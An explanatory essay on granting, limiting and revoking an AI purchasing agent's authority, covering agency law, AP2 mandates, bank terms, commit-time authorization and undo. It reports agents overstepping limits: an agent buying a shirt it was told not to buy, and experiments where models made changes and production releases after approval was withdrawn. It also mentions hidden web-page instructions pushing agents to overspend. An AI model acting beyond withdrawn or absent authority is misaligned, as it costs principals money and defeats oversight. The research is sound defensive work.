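In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should eventually hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post that Castro (2026) quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote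 that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

Amodei's two statements are compatible because they concern different reasons for requiring a human, reliability and legitimacy. Reliability is the reason to let a machine drive or dose a drug once it does so more safely than a person. Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide, and being safer doesn't give a system that right. But a system can take on so many tasks that the people nominally in charge no longer understand what they are deciding. A handover justified entirely by reliability could then weaken self-determination without anyone having chosen that.

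A useful test for any act reserved for humans is whether anybody would still have a reason to object if an AI system performed it without error. Most of the objection to AI handling routine prescription renewals would disappear, as would the objection to AI handling the part of discretion that consists of spotting unusual cases. When a reservation is based mainly on the risk of error, an institution should state what evidence would lift it, as Utah has tried to do, and should check again when the model changes, since a new version may be worse at something the old one did well.

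Some acts should be reserved for humans because of the kind of act they are. Even a flawless AI system couldn't regret a missed deadline on the purchasing manager's behalf, consent to surgery for a patient who is able to speak, decide what a city ought to care about, or take the blame for an unfair lending policy. These limits cover less than people often assume, because an AI system may still draft the apology, explain the operation, or make the first decision on a loan. The rule from *Pintarich* that a decision requires a mental process also reserves a kind of act for humans, but only for as long as the legislature keeps it. A legislature that drops the rule should make institutions stand by what their software sends out, so that taxpayers can rely on the letters they receive.

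## How should authority to sign and spend be granted and limited?

Buying packaging doesn't require a human, so the 40-person firm can let its agent do it. The firm still has to write down the limits of the agent's authority. Organisations have long set such limits in writing for their employees, and most of their methods also work for software.

Many organisations keep a schedule of delegated authority, a table of who may commit the organisation to what. One line might authorise the purchasing manager to sign orders of up to €10,000 each, with approved suppliers, for terms of up to a year. Each limit guards against something the others miss. A cap on the monthly price, for example, would not stop her from signing a ten-year contract. The schedule should also state whether she may pass this authority on. In agency law she usually may not unless her employer agrees, because her employer chose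 her for her judgment and knows nothing about the person she would pick.

Schedules often name jobs instead of people, so that they remain valid when someone resigns. A US Department of Agriculture schedule for its research agencies let the chiefs of certain contracting offices retroactively approve unauthorized purchases of up to $100,000, while larger cases went to a more senior official. The schedule also listed its amendments by date, including job titles added or removed, which helps anyone who later needs to work out who held the authority when a document was signed.

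### Warrants and unauthorized commitments

The US government is stricter than most companies. Normally only a contracting officer can sign a contract for it, and each officer holds a written certificate, usually called a warrant, that states any special limits on what they may sign. Employees who make only small purchases need a written appointment instead of a warrant.

Suppose a programme manager with no warrant tells a printer to start on 5,000 leaflets. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026) calls this an unauthorized commitment, an agreement that isn't binding solely because the official who made it lacked authority. The printer has no contract unless a suitable official ratifies the agreement, and the official may do that only if seven conditions hold:

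1. The government has accepted the goods or services, or benefits from the work in some other way.
2. The ratifying official has authority to make contracts.
3. The contract would have been proper if an appropriate contracting officer had made it.
4. A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable.
5. The contracting officer recommends payment and a government lawyer agrees, unless the agency's procedures expressly dispense with the lawyer.
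6. The agency has the money now and had it when the manager made the commitment.
7. The ratification respects any other limits in the agency's procedures.

The power to ratify unauthorized commitments starts with the head of the contracting activity, and nobody may delegate it below the chief of a contracting office. Agencies must also avoid using ratification in a way that encourages more of these commitments. A firm should take the same care with an AI agent. If the purchasing manager ratifies every order that goes over the limit, her staff will soon ignore the limit, and suppliers may reasonably ignore it too.

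According to LexBlog, a court can find a ratification valid even if the official skipped some required steps, provided that the official had the authority and knew the relevant facts. Courts can decide whether a ratification took place, but they can't ratify anything themselves.

Apparent authority would often protect the printer against a private business, but it generally doesn't against the federal government. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has no authority. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), in which a government insurer's local committee told wheat farmers in Idaho that their whole crop was insurable. A federal regulation excluded most of it because they had reseeded the land after winter wheat. After a drought destroyed most of the crop, the Supreme Court held five to four that the insurer didn't have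 to pay.

The rule protects public money at the expense of people like the Merrills, who had asked the obvious people and believed the answer. A private firm can't get the same protection from an internal schedule of limits, but it can get closer by telling suppliers what the limits are. With human buyers, checking those limits is rarely worth the trouble, since a supplier would have to telephone head office even about a €200 order. Software can check a limit in a fraction of a second, which makes a strict rule about actual authority much fairer to the supplier.

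### A warrant that software can check

A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that states which acts an agent may perform, within what limits and for how long. A supplier's software can rely on a mandate only if it can identify whom the agent represents.

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to verify an AI agent's authority in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three digital tokens. A user token identifies the person, and an agent token identifies and describes the agent. A delegation token, which the user signs, links the two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. They also suggested that a model could translate a plain-language instruction into exact access rules that people could inspect.

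Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases. Its documentation describes the problem that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the click with digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed that exact document.

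Suppose the purchasing manager wants packaging but won't be at her desk when the agent finds it. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with her limits, such as packaging from one of three suppliers for at most €500. The draft includes the agent's own public key and an expiry time, preferably no later than the task requires.
2. The manager reads the limits on a "trusted surface" and signs. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
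3. The agent fills a basket at a supplier's shop, and the supplier signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket. It contains a hash of the supplier's record, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the price.
5. The supplier and the companies handling the payment check the signatures and compare the purchase with the manager's limits.
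6. The supplier issues a signed receipt for the order, and the payment processor issues one for the payment.

There are two mandates of each kind. A checkout mandate shows the supplier that the agent may buy these goods. A payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, and to others in the payment chain. Each recipient sees only the limits it needs to check. If the manager is at her desk, she can skip the open mandates and sign for the exact basket herself.

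AP2 requires ordinary code for all these checks because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. Hidden instructions on a web page might cause the agent to try to spend more. The agent could then put the wrong packaging in the basket, but it couldn't raise the manager's limit without her key.

The protocol is weaker on repeated use. One open mandate should pay for one basket, so an agent may not present another unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule, even though it treats the agent as untrusted. A supplier can't enforce the rule alone because it doesn't see what the agent bought elsewhere. The credential provider is better placed to enforce it, since the agent needs a payment credential from it each time. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that OnePay, Walmart's payments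 company, has taken on the credential provider role and will help define reuse controls, spending limits and permitted merchants.

Version 0.2 also has no rules for one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Until such rules exist, the firm should forbid its agent from passing on mandates.

### A signature or a seal?

In the packaging example, the manager signs the open mandate and the agent signs the closed one. The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 treats these signatures differently, because only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A "qualified" signature, the highest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. An organisation uses an electronic seal instead. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the document came from that organisation and that nobody has changed it since.

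An AI agent is neither a natural person nor an organisation, so it can't have its own signature or seal. It could apply the firm's seal, though, much as accounting software can seal thousands of invoices without anyone looking at them. The regulation's requirements also suggest that an agent should use the firm's seal rather than a person's signature. An advanced signature, one grade below qualified, requires a key that the signatory can use under their *sole* control, while the key for an advanced seal only has to be under the organisation's control. If the manager let the agent use her personal key, the supplier would receive a document that she appeared to have signed but had never seen.

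The firm's seal is evidence of where an order came from, but whether sending that order binds the firm depends on national law. If a law or contract requires a director's signature, the seal may not be enough. A sensible arrangement would be for the manager to sign the mandate and for the agent to put the firm's seal on each order, with the mandate attached.

### What a valid signature leaves open

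If all the signatures are valid, a judge can be fairly confident that someone with the manager's key granted a certain scope of authority and that the order fell within the limits the supplier and payment companies checked. The purchase may still have been foolish or unwanted.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was within the budget, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

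Wagman proposes putting more of the user's purpose into the mandate, including conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition works well because an airline's software records whether a ticket is refundable. "Near the beach" must be turned into something like "within ten minutes' walk" before a computer can check it, and no family will think of everything in advance. More detailed mandates would prevent many bad purchases, but some decisions would still depend on how well the agent interpreted its instructions.

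Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case in which a user explicitly tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the AI company's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The agent could pay because the user had approved its access to the account weeks earlier for other purposes.

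The article proposes turning each task into limits that the other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify delegation. But Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting one company's records with another's.

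AP2 would have stopped the shirt purchase at a shop that requires a mandate, because the user never signed one. But an agent with a saved card could still have bought the shirt through an ordinary checkout page. A firm that adopts mandates therefore has to remove the agent's other ways of paying.

### The banks' terms

Engineers are working on ways to prove what customers authorized, but some banks have written terms that make such proof almost irrelevant. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. The section cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives one access to an account anyway, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorized, including actions that conflict with the customer's instructions. The customer is also responsible when the agent exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".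 If the agent leaks the password, Citi treats what other people do with it as authorized too. The section doesn't cover AI tools that Citi itself provides.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. Under its new terms, also from November, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* counts access to the bank's systems by AI agents as unauthorized, at least when the agents are designed to get around a restriction.

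The banks hold customers responsible for human delegates as well as for software. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for their delegates' transactions, even those the customer "did not want or intend". But each delegate had a separate username and password, and the customer could let a delegate view an account but not move money. A customer who gives an AI agent her own password, however, lets it do everything she can do herself.

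The terms matter even more to a business. Under Citi's agreement, the powers that come with a login override any conflicting banking resolution or power of attorney. A director who has limited the purchasing manager to €10,000 may find that the limit doesn't apply online. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement likewise removed any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers. A firm that relies on two people signing each payment would have to ask its bank for a control that works online.

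For debit cards and bank transfers, a federal rule called Regulation E gives American consumers some protection that a bank's terms can't remove. But under official guidance on the rule, a consumer who gives someone access is fully liable for transfers that exceed the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If software counts as such a person, Citi's clause mostly repeats existing law. If it doesn't, the consumer's liability is less certain. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation.

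Credit cards have a different test. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 if someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, so the cardholder's liability for an agent's purchase depends on whether the agent had any of these. The same mistaken purchase could therefore have a different outcome on another type of card.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly make customers bear losses from AI agents.

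### Limits at the shop

Retailers have more to gain from letting agents shop, and some are building tools to limit them. In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced "Agent Profiles", a gateway for agents and new terms for them. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers will be able to approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit. Walmart will keep the agent's orders separate from the customer's own. The limit might be $50 or $100, and the agent never sees a card number, according to *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026).

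This is a better design than a shared password. A customer who finds a strange order can tell whether she or the agent placed it, and the agent can't use the card details at another shop. But the spending limit applies only at Walmart. A customer who sets $100 limits at five shops lets her agent spend up to $500, and none of the shops can see the total.

Amazon blocks outside agents. Visa's tools include spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman thinks this requirement won't last, because an agent that needs approval each time only makes checkout faster. That may be true for groceries, but it is less persuasive for a flight, where one tap can prevent a booking on the wrong dates if the user reads them first.

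### Who pays when the agent goes too far?

The banks' position has some logic, because the customer chose the agent and gave it instructions, and the bank saw neither. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York disagreed at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Visa plans to handle these disputes essentially as it handles any other, by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Those questions don't help much with Wagman's holiday, because the family did want a holiday and the merchants did nothing wrong.

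Wagman suggests deciding in advance who could prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips, moving certain fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted the technology. This gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade.

On that test, no single party should always pay. If a user writes "book something nice" and dislikes the result, she could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence. If she writes "do not buy" and the agent buys, only the provider could have trained or restrained it better. If a merchant accepts an order that breaks a limit in the signed mandate, the merchant should bear the loss, because it could have checked the order against the mandate. Mandates record what the user approved, so they would make the third case easy to prove and help distinguish the first two. But the banks' terms are already in force, and no general rule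 has replaced them. A firm that wants its AI provider to share the risk will have to negotiate that in its contract.

### A mandate for the purchasing agent

The firm's agent places about 400 orders a month, for €150 on average. Its mandate might look like this:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acts | May place orders. May not approve invoices, change suppliers' bank details or settle disputes |
| Goods | Packaging, stationery and cleaning supplies |
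| Suppliers | Those on the approved list |
| Amount per order | €500, counting everything the firm would owe until the contract ends |
| Length | 30 days, with no automatic renewal |
| Total | €5,000 a day and €70,000 a month |
| Passing on | None |
| Expiry | End of the quarter, unless the purchasing manager signs again |

The purchasing manager might first ask how much the agent's mistakes will cost. Let *N* be the number of orders, *p* the share that are wrong, *c* the cap on each order and *r* the share of the money the firm gets back. The expected loss in a month is at most

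*N* × *p* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

If 1% of the orders are wrong and the firm recovers half the money, it loses 400 × 0.01 × €500 × 0.5, or €1,000. The actual loss should be lower, because most orders cost less than €500. The manager may well accept that loss if the agent saves her two days' work a month.

But €1,000 is an average, and it stays the same however the errors are spread. If they are independent, about four orders go wrong in a typical month, and more than ten do in only about one month in 370. Purchasing errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same model reads every page. If a supplier starts selling boxes in packs of 50 instead of singly, the agent may misread every box order after that. With a correlation of *ρ* between any two orders being wrong, and every order at the cap, the standard deviation of the monthly loss, a measure of how far it tends to stray from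 the average, is

*c*(1 − *r*) × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

| Correlation between errors | Expected monthly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000 | €500 |
| 0.1 | €1,000 | €3,200 |
| 1 | €1,000 | €9,900 |

In the last row, the agent makes no mistakes in 99 months out of 100 and gets all 400 orders wrong in the remaining month. That month costs the firm €100,000 after recoveries. It could cost €200,000, because a supplier that takes back one wrong order may refuse to take back many at once.

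A cap on each order does nothing about this, because it doesn't limit the number of orders. An agent caught in a loop could place 4,000, and an agent could also split a €2,000 purchase into four. The monthly total of €70,000 leaves some room above normal spending of about €60,000 and cuts the worst month from €200,000 to €70,000 before recoveries. The daily total limits the damage further if the manager looks through the day's orders each evening, because a fault can then commit the firm to at most €5,000 before she has a chance to notice it.

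The firm's purchasing system should add up the agent's orders and refuse the next one when the total reaches the cap. The agent shouldn't keep count itself, since a fault that makes it order too much may also make it miscount. Suppliers can't do it either, because each sees only its own sales. A separate payment card with its own daily limit is a useful backup for one-time purchases.

This mandate doesn't cover the two-year delivery-tracking service, because the service isn't on the list of goods, lasts longer than 30 days, and has a full price far above €500. A supplier that checks mandates would have to refuse the order. If the supplier doesn't check them, the purchasing system has to stop the agent before it clicks "I accept".

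## Can the authority or the act be taken back?

The purchasing manager signs the agent's mandate for the quarter and changes her mind two weeks later. "Cancel" could mean three things. She can revoke the agent's authority, which prevents new orders but doesn't undo those already sent. She can stop an order still waiting in the firm's system. Or she can try to undo an order the supplier has already accepted, though that alone won't stop the agent from ordering more.

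Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* draws a related distinction between annulling a speech act and retracting it. Annulment reveals that the act never took effect, as when a couple discovers that a fake priest married them. Retraction ends the effects of a valid act from then on. In November 2000, Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then took the concession back when the count in Florida tightened. He was no longer committed to it, but he had still conceded for a while. Retraction also does not undo the act's causal consequences, so a listener angered by the original words may stay angry.

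The firm's records should distinguish void approvals from withdrawn ones. If the agent approved an invoice without the authority to do so, the approval is void. If the finance manager approved it and later changed their mind, the approval is withdrawn, and a clerk who paid the invoice before the withdrawal had a valid approval.

Caponetto argues that speakers can retract only their own acts, and that the retraction has to reach the people the act was addressed to. An organisation can count as the speaker. In 2018 Amnesty International withdrew an award it had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, in a letter signed by a secretary general who wasn't in office when the award was made. The purchasing manager can likewise take back what the agent said in the firm's name. *Nevermind* (2024) treats every retraction as a proposal that the other side can reject. That fits a contract, which one party usually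 can't end alone, better than it fits an internal approval, which the finance manager can withdraw without the payments clerk's consent.

### Authority that outlives its revocation

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can normally revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. But under section 3.11, revocation doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party dealing with the agent can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

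If a firm retires its purchasing agent on 1 March, a forgotten scheduled task might still send a packaging order on 3 March. A supplier that has filled a year of orders from the same account has no reason to doubt this one, so the firm will probably have to pay for it.

Other legal systems reach similar results using different tests. Under Article 2.2.10 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, the end of an agent's authority has no effect against a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. Under Switzerland's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), the principal remains bound until the agent learns that its authority has ended, unless the third party already knew.

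The principal therefore has to notify others besides the agent. *Sec 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority*, from an older treatise on contracts, requires notice to everyone who has dealt with the agent and to anyone else the earlier agency is likely to mislead. It makes an exception for an agent authorized to perform a single act, because the authority ends once the act is performed. So a firm that gives its agent a separate mandate for each purchase, and shows that mandate to the supplier, has far fewer people to notify when it changes its mind.

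The form of the notice can matter too. Under the German Civil Code, in LawEuro's translation, a principal who has announced someone's authority must revoke the announcement in the same manner. If the agent carries a letter of authorisation, the authority lasts until the agent returns the letter or the principal has it declared invalid. Neither rule protects a third party who knew, or ought to have known, that the authority had ended. A digital mandate works like such a letter, but returning the file doesn't remove the copies. The firm therefore needs either a place where suppliers' software can check whether a mandate is still valid, or an expiry date close enough that an old copy does little harm.

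Telling an AI agent to stop is harder than telling a junior buyer, because a chat message saying "don't order anything else" may never reach a second copy of the agent or a task that starts overnight. The firm should first block the agent's login and payment card, then write to the suppliers. If it writes to them first, the agent can still order from a supplier that hasn't opened the email.

Under the UNIDROIT rule, an agent whose authority has ended may still do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. That makes sense for a lawyer with a filing deadline the next morning. For a software agent, the firm would do better to list the permitted final steps, such as passing unanswered messages to a person, so that the agent doesn't have to decide what is necessary.

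### Checking authority at the last moment

An agent often reads an approval, spends some time preparing and acts later, when the approval may be gone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization. The system that carries out an act checks the authority for it at the moment the act takes effect, in the same indivisible step. At that moment, at least one complete justification must hold, with five parts:

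- **A live grant.** Someone with the power to approve this exact act has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- **Current premises.** The facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a document, are still true.
- **Finished dependencies.** Any step that had to come first is complete.
- **A binding to the act.** The target, operation and content are the ones the grant covers.
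- **A permitted path.** Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the request comes from.

Let *c* be the exact act and *J* a justification consisting of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and a path *e*. Leaving out two routine conditions, that no required part is missing and that each comes from a trusted issuer, the definition is

Valid(*J*, *c*) = Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*) ∧ Coherent(*J*)

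Authorized(*c*) ⟺ ∃*J* Valid(*J*, *c*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃*J* means "there is at least one *J* such that". *J* is coherent if all its parts were issued for that same justification.

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why coherence is needed. Approval 3 allows a change to the ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version. Approval 4 is later revoked, while approval 3 stays in force.

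| Evidence | Is the grant live? | Is the ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes |

A program that checks separately for a live grant and a current version will find both and allow the change, even though no live approval covers the current version of the ticket. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, so checking signatures wouldn't catch the error. Under commit-time authorization, each piece of evidence is tied to a specific justification, and a single justification has to pass every test. If another approver has approved version 8, the change can go ahead despite the two bad approvals.

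Mismatches between approvals and acts have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about the agents OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all for faults that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

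### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 office-style tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent finished the task without authority.

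| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

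The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way of discovering the change. A human employee in that position would still have had actual authority under the Restatement, since a revocation takes effect only on notice. In the other 14 cases, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

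Notices worked well for the stronger models. Qwen did worse, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures it sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it, and GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

Even a careful agent can lose its authority just after its last check, so the system that carries out the act must check that authority too. In a second experiment, agents fixed bugs in Requests, a Python code library, and published the results. After an agent had read the approval to publish to production (the live version), the release owner silently withdrew the approval. In one set-up, the publishing service checked only whether the code was in the expected state. GPT, Sonnet and Fable then made 12 production releases in 12 runs, all without authority, and the code passed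 its tests every time.

In the other set-up, the service also checked the approval in the same step as publication, and no unauthorized release went through. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agents instead published to a separate test version, which they had their own approval for and which was the fallback named in the instructions. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got far enough to publish anything.

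Scoring only task completion can hide such failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, whose scorer checks only the final state of the database. The scorer gave full marks to all 13 runs in which an agent changed a customer's records after losing permission.

### The cost and limits of a last-moment check

The check takes very little time. With Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, the admission step took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than with a simpler authorization program. The whole operation took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that.

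A single indivisible check is harder when one system holds the approvals and another carries out the act. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact act. But withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. If reservations last ten seconds, the authority can last up to about ten seconds after it is revoked. This resembles lingering apparent authority, but it is brief and has a fixed end.

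Shorter reservations narrow this gap, but some expire before the agent can use them. With 16 programs working at once on separate records, about 95% to 97% of acts finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because its change made the other approvals out of date.

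Computer-checked proofs show that every act the method accepts has a live grant given for the current version. The proofs assume that the services issuing the evidence are honest, that every protected act passes through the check, and that the policy names every fact that matters. If the firm's policy doesn't require the price to stay the same, an approval for boxes at 60 cents will also let through an order at 90 cents.

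If an approval names too many facts, an irrelevant change can invalidate it. In one test, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of the whole ticket, and an edit to a field unrelated to the task led to 16 refusals across the five models. A firm has to decide which changes would make an approver want to look again.

### Correcting a mistaken order

Once an order has taken effect, the firm needs a legal ground to undo it. Section 10 of UETA, the American model statute on electronic transactions, provides two, which appear in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

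The ground that suits a business applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. That party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure too. Suppose the firm and its packaging supplier agree that the supplier's software will request confirmation of any order above 1,000 boxes. The agent orders 10,000 instead of 100, and the software doesn't request it. The firm has followed the procedure, so it can avoid the order.

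The other ground protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 can cancel the order if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report the error and either return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and she must not have used or benefited from the goods.

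Stern and Greenwood read this rule more broadly in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. They think a customer whose shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one can reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. The text of the statute doesn't clearly support this, because the mistake has to be the individual's and the automated system has to be someone else's. Here the customer's own software made the mistake. She could argue that her software's acts count as hers, so its errors do too, but a court might answer that the statute deliberately distinguishes individuals from electronic agents. Neither reading would cover the 40-person firm, because it isn't an individual.

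They suggest that companies let customers review and correct a purchase before it becomes final, which is sound advice whatever a court decides. A customer who had that chance and did nothing has arguably adopted the purchase, which makes a later dispute less likely.

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel regardless of who made the mistake. Consumers in the European Union who buy online generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, though not from hotel bookings for fixed dates or goods made to order. For a consumer whose agent has bought the wrong thing, this may be the simplest remedy if she finds out in time. Desai and Riedl want agents to give explanations that help users see when and how to reverse an action, and these would have to arrive before the period ends. Businesses don't have this right to withdraw, so the firm can't use it to get out of its two-year delivery-tracking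 contract.

### What "undo" restores

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state (its context and accumulated information) from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always return the agent's context to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the changes in the world. If someone restarts the purchasing agent from a copy saved before it paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, describes such duplicated acts and recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer a way to roll back changes.

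Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here come from the purchasing firm.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a quotation | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private note | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ordering boxes that the supplier will take back for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
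| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to the purchasing system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending one supplier's prices to another | Never act alone |

The earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody saved it in full, whoever wants to restore it already has the power to do so, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. If an agent leaks a price by email, the last condition is not met, even if the agent deletes the email a minute later. The firm can apologise, pay compensation or ask the recipient not to use the figure, but the recipient still knows it.

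A promise that someone has relied on has the same problem. Suppose a supplier turned away another customer because a firm promised to buy. The supplier can release the firm from its promise, but the other customer may have gone elsewhere. The firm can compensate the supplier for the lost business, which is often enough between companies.

Even a technically perfect undo can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file alone when the agent and the other writer had changed the same line.

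They also found that an undo command can remove the wrong change in Git, a tool that keeps successive versions of code. An agent saved a change, and a contributor then saved another on top of it. The command meant to undo the agent's change removed the contributor's from the current history and left the agent's in place. An undo feature therefore has to check what has happened since the act, as well as what things looked like before it.

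The classes measure only whether someone can reverse an act, and the suggested rules become impractical if a firm ignores how much harm the act could do. Every email to a supplier is irreversible because it tells an outsider something, but a manager who had to approve each "thank you, received" would soon stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi say that rating reversibility doesn't replace judging severity. The labels are also unsettled. When Sufi, with AI help, reviewed a sample of tools, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels and most of the others were stricter, partly because of different assumptions about who might see the result.

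### Buying time with a delay

Since some acts can't be undone, a firm may prefer to delay their effect. Email programs do this by holding a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". Similarly, under UNIDROIT's contract principles (2004), an offer takes effect when it reaches the other party, and the sender can withdraw even an irrevocable offer if the withdrawal arrives before the offer or at the same time.

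Where a delay happens affects who bears the burden. If the firm holds an order in its own system, the supplier doesn't know about it and can rely on it once it arrives. The firm instead faces slower deliveries and occasionally misses a price. If the firm sends the order at once but keeps a right to cancel, much of the burden falls on the supplier, which can't safely cut cardboard or turn away other customers until the cancellation period ends.

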